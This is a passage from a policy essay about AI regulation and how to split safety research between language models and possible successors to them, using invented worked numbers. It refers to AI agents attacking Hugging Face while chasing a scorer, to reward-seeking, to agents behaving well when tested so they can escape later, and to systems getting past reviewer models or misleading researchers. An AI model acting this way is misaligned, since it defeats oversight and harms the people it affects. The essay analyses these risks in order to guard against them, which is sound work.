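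In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one. It would also let the government block training or release. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

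LeCun had already told Forlini in October that warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were "incredibly destructive". On 22 November he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He was replying to a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, not to the new plan. Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models.

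### What a disappointing release can show

Sacks's evidence concerns one scenario, in which a single company's AI improves itself and leaves every rival behind. This hadn't happened by August 2025, since the leading companies were still evenly matched, but Sacks himself added that "this could change". Close competition also carries a risk. Amodei argues that commercial pressure can set off a race to the bottom on safety, and Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology and is one of Amodei's harsher critics, agrees with him on this.

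GPT-5 was also a poor measure of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger model, and that AI abilities were still advancing fast. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their historical rate. A government that planned for a slowdown would have been wrong within 15 months, and California took a year just to replace SB 1047 with a milder law.

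People who worry about AI have made the opposite mistake of overestimating a model's danger. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice-president of research, held back the full version of GPT-2 because it might flood the internet with convincing fake news. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) (in Chinese) describes a test in which Cornell researchers measured how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI released the full version that November, so the false alarm delayed it by about nine months.

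### Which rules need AGI to be near

The costs of the two kinds of mistake depend on the rule. A rule is worth having when

cost of the rule < chance of catastrophe × share of catastrophes the rule prevents × damage

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and that either of two rules would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. Compulsory incident reports that cost the industry $500 million a year would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.05%. A compulsory delay that costs $5 billion a year would pay for itself only if the chance is above 0.5%. Someone who lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1% because of the off-ramp claim should therefore stop supporting the delay but still support the reports.

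California's current law, SB 53, requires much less of AI developers than some other proposals would. According to the California State Senate, it follows a principle of "trust, but verify" by making large companies' safety protocols public. It also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state.

| Rule | What would make it worth having | Does the off-ramp claim weaken the case? |
|---|---|---|
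| Report serious incidents (SB 53) | Today's models cause incidents that outsiders need to know about | No |
| Publish safety protocols (SB 53) | Companies may cut corners when nobody can see | Hardly |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next (Amodei) | Models already speed up AI research a lot | Only if their limits stop them doing so |
| Let the government block a training run (Amodei) | Training could produce something dangerous before anyone releases it | Yes, for language models |
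| Limit how far AI may exceed human ability (OpenAI's leaders) | Present methods could soon lead to superintelligence | Yes |

Amodei's general case for rules doesn't depend on a particular timeline for AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This applies to a mediocre model with internet access as well as to a brilliant one.

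LeCun's view that the break-ins of 2026 were preventable also supports the case for regulation, and he added that many labs don't understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini notes. When a company causes a preventable accident because it lacks basic competence, governments usually respond with compulsory standards. In Seoul, LeCun himself drew a comparison with jets, which are safe partly because a new design can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

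He would probably answer that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, since he objects mainly to rules on research and development. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test inside OpenAI, so a law that covered only products would not have applied to it.

### A sceptic who wants regulation

People can be sceptical of language models and still support regulating AI, as Gary Marcus does. He called deep learning a dead end for general intelligence before ChatGPT existed, and he shares LeCun's view that the industry oversells its products. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should review AI systems for safety before wide release, as it does with drugs. He also wanted a monitoring agency with the power to withdraw systems already on the market. He backed SB 1047, though he thought it far too weak. In 2026 he applied the same idea when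 he called for a recall of AI agents.

LeCun and Marcus share the same estimate of language models but have different harms in mind, a takeover for LeCun and unreliable products for Marcus. Marcus's argument would be somewhat weaker if the models became reliable. Neither man's opinion of language models settles what to do about a successor, and a power to recall only chatbots would not apply to one.

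### The charge of regulatory capture

Rules can favour big companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue spends 0.04% of it, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. This is why legislators exempt small developers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million of annual revenue.

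Sacks's charge is also about motive. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, but leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also asking for limits. Support from all the leading companies is equally consistent with genuine alarm and with a cartel, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

People who distrust Amodei's motives can still want tougher rules than he does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It did so in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Amodei had compared METR's access to Anthropic with the work of bank examiners, but Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should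 Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules and to exempt small competitors. It would be a reason to have no rules only if every possible rule helped incumbents more than it protected the public, which seems unlikely for a duty to report break-ins. The risk also doesn't depend on how good language models are. If they were close to superintelligence, a company would gain even more from a law that shut out its rivals.

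LeCun's motives are open to the same suspicion, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong either. When he criticized SB 1047, he worked for a company that gave its models away, and he now chairs one that is trying to replace language models.

### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a better reason to be wary of strict controls, one that doesn't depend on the off-ramp claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly even if AI keeps improving quickly, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

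Resilience means that when something goes wrong, less breaks and people recover sooner. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack whether a criminal, a language model or some future system carried it out. Laboratories that check orders for dangerous DNA make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because one failure or abuse of power could then do enormous damage. They also want governments to collect much better evidence on how people use AI and how it fails.

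The strongest policy argument on the sceptical side is for better defences. They are useful even if AI progress is slow, and useful sooner if it is fast. Building them also doesn't require predicting what kind of AI will come next.

Byrnes would say that resilience measures don't go far enough. *Foom & Doom 1* uses "free energy" to mean opportunities for an AI to gain power that nobody has yet taken or closed off, such as computers with weak security or people who are easy to manipulate. A network that keeps out every human hacker and every language model may still have hundreds of openings for something much cleverer. Byrnes thinks that several years of living with mediocre AGI would not use up the opportunities open to a superintelligence. If he is right, resilience protects against language models and their early successors, but later gives people little more than some extra time. Kapoor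 and his colleagues would reply that he is assuming the sudden jump that they doubt.

### What a computing threshold would miss

Worried sceptics instead object that regulation focuses on the wrong thing, the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives for the earlier bill. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

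Regulators have good reasons to count the operations used to train a model. A company knows the number before training ends, and among language models from the same period, more computing usually means more ability. But that relation is specific to language models, and estimates of how much computing a successor to them would need differ enormously.

| Estimate of the computing needed to train a successor | Operations | EU threshold | SB 53 threshold |
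|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 500 times too low | 5,000 times too low |
| One human lifetime, by the commenter's estimate | 3 × 10²³ | 33 times too low | 333 times too low |
| An inefficient first version, 1,000 lifetimes (Greenblatt) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Over | Over |
| Thirty years at the forum sceptic's figure for the brain | 10²⁷ | Over | Over |

Byrnes guesses that ten H100 chips would be enough, but they would take more than 300 years to do enough computing to reach California's threshold. He calls hardware on that scale "all-but-impossible to track or govern", and thinks that knowing what runs in every giant data centre would help only marginally. On Greenblatt's account, the thresholds would catch the first version but miss the more efficient ones that followed, though by then regulators would at least know what to look for.

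Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a related criticism when he vetoed SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that concentrating on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection didn't rest on AI being overhyped, and he wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. That would cover a small medical model that SB 1047 left out, but not the case Byrnes fears most, in which a system becomes superintelligent before anyone deploys it.

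Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. This is only a partial remedy, because someone would first have to notice the model, and the Act mostly doesn't apply to research until a company puts a model on the market. SB 53 covers the risks of using a model inside the company, but only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

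Lowering the threshold creates the problem LeCun complains about. A limit of 10²² operations would cover the successor to language models that Byrnes describes, but also thousands of harmless university and start-up projects. A high threshold spares small developers from rules written for large companies, but it also leaves them unsupervised if they build something dangerous. No single threshold avoids both problems, so sceptics of language models who worry about AI risk want to lower it, and the others want to raise it.

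### Measuring how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders have suggested another yardstick. In late November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They would measure ability by perplexity, which is calculated from the prediction error in pretraining:

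perplexity = e^(average error per token)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.30 has an average error of about 1.2 and a perplexity of about 3.3, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.3 tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI has found that perplexity tracks the progress of its own models well.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at proofs or programming without making it any better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached the limit on perplexity would have good reason to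 spend its money on reinforcement learning instead. If varied reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, as the o3 experiments suggest, a limit meant to slow AI down could let its abilities keep growing while its motives get worse.

Those objections apply to language models. A system that isn't built on text, such as LeCun's planner, which would learn mainly from video, may have no perplexity to report. A brain-like AGI might learn to read as people do and still be poor at guessing the next word of a web page. People are worse at that than language models, yet they start companies and invent sciences. A limit on perplexity would allow such a system however capable it was.

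That is no reason for labs to reject the yardstick for the models they are building now. But an agreement among the leading labs would bind the companies least likely to be surprised by a successor to those models, and would not cover people building one in a small laboratory.

### Campaigns that help the replacements

Efforts to slow AI down can also go wrong if they treat language models as the only danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes judged that such a pause would probably be good if AGI comes from systems much like today's language models, but probably counterproductive if it comes from something very different. He based this on a trade-off he expects between scaling and the search for better algorithms.

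Byrnes later added a political worry. He thinks the most dangerous people are researchers who play with small models and publish what they find, and that a campaign against language models lets them present themselves as allies who dislike language models too. He says that almost everyone he can think of in this kind of research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince government regulators as easily as they have convinced themselves. AMI Labs' promise of "controllable and safe" systems uses the same vocabulary.

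Byrnes attributes an answer to campaigners and only partly disputes it. For decades people warned in general terms about a future superintelligence, and hardly anybody listened. The public started to pay attention when the warnings were about chatbots they could see for themselves. A message that covers every possible kind of AI is more accurate, but it may persuade nobody.

His worry is more convincing about lobbying than about public opinion. A minister who has just heard that language models are uncontrollable may well fund someone offering an alternative. A campaign can reduce that risk by asking what evidence there is that the alternative is safe. Campaigns that oppose all AI beyond human control are also harder to turn into support for a rival design.

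### Rules that don't depend on the kind of AI

Some rules would apply unchanged to a successor to language models. Incident reporting duties and liability for damage can cover any AI system. Containment rules can require developers to isolate an agent from the internet during dangerous tests, whatever its architecture. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 California officials proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside labs, and that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

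That last category describes a process, so it applies whether or not the AI doing the improving is a language model. It still wouldn't cover everything Byrnes has in mind, because he thinks a system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in ordinary training, before doing any research on itself. Incident reports and liability have a more general weakness, because they take effect only after some harm has occurred. They would work well if a successor improved gradually and made visible mistakes on the way.

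In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a rule that would take effect earlier. They identify dangerous systems by what they are designed to do. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans that it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Such an agent has a reason to remove people who might withhold its reward or interfere with its goal. They propose that nobody should be allowed to build a sufficiently capable agent of this kind, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build one.

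They want a ban instead of a test because a test that gives a very capable agent a real chance to escape is itself dangerous. If the test doesn't give it that chance, an agent that notices it is being tested has every reason to behave well, so testers learn nothing about what it would do if it could escape.

The definition covers much of what the worried sceptics fear. It would include LeCun's planner with layered goals and Silver and Sutton's agents, but not a chatbot trained only to imitate people. Current language models are harder to classify. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that last hours, and the models may have learned to plan even though nobody wrote a planner into them. A regulator would have to decide how many hours count as long-term and whether an ability that emerged in training counts as designed. Companies would contest both decisions, because customers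 want agents that can complete projects.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. The proposal relies on controlling resources, and if the main resource is computing power, it has the same gap as SB 53. Byrnes expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a ban in a given year. With five companies able to build the system, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.05%. With 20,000 groups, it is

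1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A government could try to control the research before the method is known, but Byrnes thinks this is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He points out that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and a court struck the restriction down as unconstitutional. Officials would also have to recognise the important paper among thousands of similar ones, which researchers themselves usually can't do.

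Byrnes asks for voluntary restraint rather than regulation. Researchers could keep their most important ideas about AGI to themselves, and their managers could stop basing pay and promotion on publications. He admits that this would delay AGI very little. Chollet complained that OpenAI had set AGI back by years when it stopped publishing openly, but Byrnes would see that delay as a benefit. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check a new system, and LeCun, who wants open research, would see it as another way for a few companies to keep control.

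Byrnes also supports some modest legal changes, such as a public assurance that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and perhaps changes to liability. Whistleblower protection would suit his scenario better than most rules because it need not depend on how much computing power a developer uses. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at developers above its computing threshold. Extending that protection to everyone who works on AI would add little burden, and if a dangerous system ever runs on ten chips, a colleague may be the only person able to report it.

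## How should belief in the off-ramp change safety priorities?

Laws can slow or expose a dangerous project, but someone still has to know how to make the system safe. Few people work on that, and nearly all study language models. Whether some of them should switch to studying a successor depends on how the off-ramp claim affects the total risk, which reflects both when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is.

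### The effect on total risk

In the earlier worked example, AGI arrived by way of language models at a rate of 10% a year and by other routes at 3%. Suppose now that AGI leads to catastrophe 10% of the time if it is a language model and 50% of the time if it is a reward-driven successor, and that whichever arrives first settles the outcome. (These numbers are invented too.) The risk over *t* years is then

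chance of AGI within *t* years × (0.10 × 10% + 0.03 × 50%) ÷ 0.13

The second part, the average danger of the two routes, is about 19%. If language models can't become AGI, that average rises to 50%, but AGI is less likely to arrive within the period.

| Period | Both routes open | Language models insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| 20 years | 17.8% | 22.6% |

The delay slightly outweighs the extra danger over ten years, but not over 20. This result depends heavily on the successor's 50% figure. The insufficiency of language models raises the risk over 20 years only if that figure is above about 30%, and over ten years only if it is above about 61%. Someone who thinks a successor would be no more dangerous than a language model can find the off-ramp claim reassuring over both periods.

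So far the successor's figure has stayed at 50% however long people have to prepare. Suppose instead that alignment research cuts it by a fixed fraction every year. The risk over 20 years becomes:

| Yearly cut in the successor's figure | Both routes open | Language models insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.6% |
| 2% | 16.6% | 18.9% |
| 5% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 10.3% |

Cutting the 50% risk by 5% a year would bring it down to about 30% after ten years and 18% after 20. At roughly that pace, the extra time makes up for the extra danger, and at a faster pace the off-ramp would lower the overall risk. But extra time helps only if people use it for research that applies to the successor.

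### Which safety work would carry over

| Kind of work | Would it carry over to a reward-driven successor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Mostly not | It chooses among habits learned from human text, and the successor would start without any |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Only if the successor thinks in text | A transformer has to write out long reasoning because it has a fixed number of layers, but a system that learns as it thinks need not |
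| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a network) | The methods might, the findings would not | Researchers can look for concepts in any neural network, but the successor's would change as it learned |
| Evaluations | The tests would, but the results would go out of date | A hacking test works on any system, but one that keeps learning may pass next month what it fails today |
| Secure testing | Yes | Cutting a computer off from the internet works the same way whatever program is running on it |
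| Reward-function design | Yes | The reward function would shape everything the successor came to want |
| Theory of agency | Yes | It deals with anything that pursues goals, whatever it is made of |
| Institutions | Mostly | Trained staff and reporting channels don't depend on the kind of AI, but rules tied to computing power do |

Greenblatt disputes the top of this table. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that feedback training, interpretability and control (ways of using an AI safely even if it is misaligned) seem to transfer straightforwardly. He thinks that if a paradigm like MuZero returns, its developers will probably use language models as a component. The successor would then inherit some human habits that feedback training could select from. Byrnes complains in the essay that some colleagues see too little difference between the two kinds of system. As an example, he quotes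 Christiano's 2023 remark that the basic paradigm had not changed in any way relevant to alignment for more than ten years, a period that includes both MuZero and GPT-4.

The field's history gives each side some support. Researchers studied reward loopholes in game-playing agents long before labs started training language models on checkable tasks, where the same problem appeared. So an understanding of the problem carried over to a very different kind of system. Remedies seem to carry over less well. Inoculation prompting, for example, doesn't work on an agent that hasn't learned to respond to instructions.

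Evaluations have a related weakness. Testers try to find the most an AI can do so that they know what to guard against. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test but work it out later. Developers would have to repeat the tests for as long as the system was in use, or limit how much it could learn between them.

Secure testing is useful whoever is right about language models. The 2026 break-ins happened because test environments leaked, and Byrnes lists test procedures among the things people should sort out before a successor looks important. Isolation would have prevented most of the incidents so far, though a sufficiently capable system might persuade someone to let it out or find a flaw that nobody knew about.

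Reward-function design is the least developed item in the table. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to get more of it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who mostly study how the brain learns from reward and hardly ever study the reward itself. Yet a tiny change to the reward can make an enormous difference. A program like AlphaZero that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes extremely good at winning, but if the programmer swaps the signs, it becomes extremely good at losing.

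Byrnes had successors in mind, but a commenter argued that the work would help with language models too. Labs already reward models for following a written specification or constitution, as another model interprets it. According to the commenter, most alignment research examines the results of those few schemes, and there is little theory about what other rewards would do. If so, studying reward functions on today's models could help with both kinds of AI.

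Theory of agency carries over to other kinds of AI because it assumes so little, but that also makes it hard to use. Herd (2026) argues in *My research agenda and work* that most alignment research either studies current systems or theorises about idealised agents. In Herd's view, people who study current systems tacitly assume that the AI that matters will resemble them, while theorists assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so they have to solve the problem for every possible agent. Herd, who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled the brain, tries to do something in between by predicting how the first AI able to take over would work. This gives researchers more to work with, but much of the result could be useless if the prediction is wrong.

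### Why Byrnes wants successor work to start now

Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, or at least talk as though they do.

He argues for early work because he expects a fast takeoff. He thinks a successor will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and that alignment needs slow conceptual work that can't be finished in that time. Researchers therefore have to do it while the successor is obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or earlier. They can start before anyone builds the successor because human brains already exist, and neuroscience is evidence about the successor if it works on the same principles as the brain.

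In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes imagines developers whose program has a slot for a reward function. At first they put in something obvious, and when the AI misbehaves they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Eventually this stops working, and a failure becomes catastrophic. If they notice the danger in time, they will search the published research for a better reward function, and Byrnes wants them to find one there.

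Waiting makes it more likely that a successor arrives before the research is finished. As a rough calculation, suppose the research takes ten years and a successor has a 3% chance of arriving each year. If work starts today, the chance that the successor arrives first is 26%. If work starts in five years, it is 36%. If everyone waits for a clear sign and then has only two years left, the research would have to go five times as fast to finish in time.

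The argument's weakness is that nobody can be sure early work is on the right track. Byrnes compares his 2025 alignment research to wading through waist-deep mud. He says neuroscience is much easier because it has plenty of experimental evidence and its questions are known to have answers. He has two broad plans and thinks both have severe problems. One is to give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to obey the law or invent a better solar cell, but its understanding of those ideas may change through continual learning. The other is to give it something like human social instincts, but these may not work in an AI that doesn't live as people do.

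Early research could still help if both plans fail. Knowing why a reward function fails would save developers from trying it, and a convincing argument that no safe one exists would be a strong reason not to build the system. Byrnes lists proving that no solution exists among his aims.

LeCun sees no such urgency. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent incidents with AI agents mainly exposed weaknesses in existing safeguards, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. 박 reports that he also said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is a milder view of language models than he took at Harvard in 2024, when he wanted safety by design rather than by fine-tuning.

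Even if he is right that engineering can solve the problem, people still have to do that engineering, and the new systems he wants would make it harder. These systems are meant to let robots take actions they weren't trained for, and designers have the least evidence that guardrails will work for those actions. His design only sketches the social part of the objective, so even by his account more research is needed before a general version is ready. He will have time for that research only if the new systems improve as gradually as he expects.

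### Why others put present systems first

The usual reason for working on language models is that they are more urgent and easier to do something about. Byrnes calls this the charitable explanation in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*.

The worked example supports the claim about urgency. With both routes open, about half of the 20-year risk from language models falls in the first five years. If language models are insufficient, less than a third of the successor's 20-year risk falls in those years. Alignment research that takes ten years would not help much if the danger arrives in three years.

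Current systems also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 from different points in training, an experiment nobody can run on a system that hasn't been invented. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, bases its case for more safety research mainly on current systems. It says that revenue from frontier models had risen by more than 400% in a year and that safety incidents now affect millions of users.

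These are good reasons for most researchers to work on language models, but weaker reasons for nearly all of them to do so. If researchers choose questions by how easily they can get evidence, they will keep studying language models however likely they think a successor is, and will have little to offer if one appears. Experiments on language models also help with a successor only as far as the results carry over. Work on feedback training and the monitoring of written reasoning carries over least, and these methods are a large part of what keeps current models in check.

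Market pressure adds to the imbalance. A company that sells an assistant has to stop it from insulting or deceiving customers, so it will pay for some alignment research on language models anyway. Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. If he is right, governments and charities have a reason to fund that research.

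### Hoping that language models get there first

Some people accept that a successor to language models would be more dangerous, and conclude that it would be better if AGI came from language models before anyone built that successor. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made an early case for this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They studied agents built around a language model, whose beliefs, desires and plans are ordinary sentences stored in files. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a written life story, recorded what happened to it and used the important memories to plan the next day.

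Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design reduces three problems. A designer can state a goal in words instead of as a formula, so the agent is less likely to exploit a badly written reward. The agent can tell a goal from the means to it, because the two are written down as different things. And people can read the files to see why it did something. They start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the argument for misalignment catastrophe into six steps, and use only the last four because they take the arrival of AGI for granted:

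0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

The argument for AI catastrophe has four steps: safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, some unsafe systems then seek power, they disempower humanity, and this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should cut the probability of catastrophe about tenfold, mostly by making the first and third steps much less likely. For example, probabilities of 0.15, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.95 for the four steps would multiply to about 1%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to prioritize developing language agents.

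Their argument assumes that an agent's real goals are the ones in its files. That was reasonable for the agents of 2023, but it fits current ones less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions in plain English, but they were trying to satisfy a scorer. A critic had predicted something like this in a reply to Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The critic disagreed that better language-model agents would be good for safety, because they expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks and less on readable steps. Labs have since moved a long way in that direction.

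Herd's version is more cautious. He sees a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take over will be an extended language model, and expects developers to give such models memory, better planning and the ability to notice their own mistakes. Some of these additions could help with safety. For instance, a separate copy of the model could review each plan before the agent acts on it. Companies might want this anyway because it saves money and avoids embarrassment. Herd acknowledges that a clever enough model could probably get around the reviewer, and that lasting memory would let an agent's aims change after its developers had tested it.

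In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives three replies to people who want to reach AGI through language models. He thinks it can't be done. If it can, he expects the resulting AGIs to invent the more dangerous kind, unless they are wiser and better at cooperating than people are. He also thinks developers would probably get there through more reinforcement learning and open-ended learning, which would remove whatever makes today's models safe.

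His second reply challenges the assumption in the risk calculation that the first arrival settles the outcome. Suppose a language-model AGI that causes no catastrophe itself has a chance *x* of leading to a successor that is as dangerous as before. The total danger of the language-model route is then

10% + 90% × *x* × 50%

If *x* is 25%, this comes to 21%, and if *x* is 100%, it comes to 55%, which is worse than meeting the successor first. The language-model route is safer until *x* reaches about 89%. A well-aligned language-model AGI might also make the successor safer or persuade people not to build it. So language models remain preferable despite Byrnes's second reply, unless he is nearly certain of it. His third reply is more damaging because it challenges the 10% figure.

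People who want language models to reach AGI first would do better to keep them easy to oversee than to speed them up. In the worked example, doubling the language-model rate to 20% a year lowers the risk over 20 years from 17.8% to 15.1%, because language models more often arrive first. That benefit would disappear if hurrying also raised the danger of a language-model AGI from 10% to a little over 13%, and rushed testing could easily raise it that much.

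### How to divide the effort

Nobody knows which kind of AI will become AGI, so the question is how many people should work on each. If there is a 70% chance that language models can become AGI, the same invented numbers give a 20-year risk of about 19%, with 5 percentage points from language models and 14 from a successor.

Now suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers, 950 working on language models and 50 on successors, and that doubling the number working on one kind of AI cuts the risk from that kind by a fifth. Moving 50 people to successors would double that group and remove nearly 3 points of risk. The language-model group would shrink by about 5%, adding less than 0.1 points. Even if doubling the successor group cut the risk from successors by only 1%, the move would be slightly worthwhile.

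The result is so lopsided because the successor group starts out so small. The calculation undervalues the larger group's work by assuming that none of it carries over, when some of the work in the table would. It also treats work on a machine nobody has seen as comparable with work on one that anybody can test. The numbers would justify moving nearly half the field, which is too extreme a conclusion to take literally. But they make it hard to defend a split as uneven as the one Byrnes describes, even for someone who expects language models to reach AGI.

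Byrnes wants different people to prepare for different kinds of AGI, and he supports serious planning for the possibility that he is wrong about language models. Working on both language models and their successors is easier than it sounds, because the two need different people and equipment. Research on current models requires access to them and a lot of computing power. Research on successors requires small models that run on cheap hardware and people who know neuroscience or older kinds of reinforcement learning, many of whom would add little to a team training chatbots.

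A funder with no opinion about the off-ramp could first fund work that helps either way, such as secure testing and reward-function design, then support a modest number of people on problems specific to successors. If early successors turned out to be weak but useful for years, researchers could study them directly, and this separate effort could merge with the rest of the field. If language models started to build on their own discoveries, the case for moving people to language model safety would be stronger.

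### Whether language models can help align their successor

If language models are good at research, perhaps they could work out how to align the successor before it arrives. Byrnes is doubtful about using AI for alignment research in general. He argues that an AI that isn't already aligned won't care whether the solution works. At best it will care about impressing people, and there is plenty of evidence that wrong ideas about alignment can do that. At worst it will try to mislead them.

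He worries less about the motives of language models, which he calls basically fine, than about their ability. He favours using them where they help, but expects them to remain tools. In December 2025, he was giving them finished drafts to check for typing errors and unexplained jargon. He found their advice usually bad, though sometimes useful, and didn't use them to think through new research.

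Much of what happened in 2026 counts against that estimate, since language models have proved theorems nobody else could and designed experiments more efficiently than experts. But he doubts their ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and Claude Fable 5 did only a little better than guessing on the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected.

Believing the off-ramp claim is also in tension with relying on language models to solve this problem. Someone who thinks language models can't open up a new field should not expect them to found the science of reward functions by themselves, and thinking they could is a reason to be less sure that they are an off-ramp. The two beliefs are compatible only if people supply the new concepts and language models do the work that follows from them.

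Byrnes's plan for 2026 includes writing candidate reward functions in rough code, designing training environments to go with them, and deciding which parts can be tested in advance. Language-model agents could turn each candidate into a program, train thousands of small agents on it, and record which ones deceived their supervisors when they had the chance. They could also search the neuroscience literature for evidence about how the brain produces compassion. A person could check most of this work without trusting the language models.

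Checking matters because language models can produce ideas much faster than people can judge them. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 reward functions, of which 20 would really help. If reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, they will accept 18 good proposals and 196 bad ones, so only about one in 12 accepted proposals is useful. If experiments instead accept 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones, about 18 of the 28 accepted are good. A model that had learned to please its graders would make reviewing harder because its bad proposals would be convincing. But the experiments would have to catch failures that appear only in very capable agents, which tests on small agents may miss.

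Faster research isn't automatically safer. Suppose that at today's pace a successor is 20 years away and a way to align it is 30 years away. If language models triple the speed of both, the successor arrives in under seven years and the solution in ten, which is still too late. If they triple the speed of alignment research but only double that of the search for a successor, both arrive in ten years. The outcome depends on how much more language models speed up alignment research than the search for a successor.

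Researchers have some control over how much their use of language models speeds up a successor. In Byrnes's theory, the brain's reward function and its main learning method are in different parts of the brain. Asking language models to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce kindness should therefore speed up a successor much less than asking them to explain how the cortex learns. The two kinds of research aren't fully separate, because an agent with a better reward function may also be more useful. Labs will probably ask both questions, and answers about the cortex are likely to make them more money.
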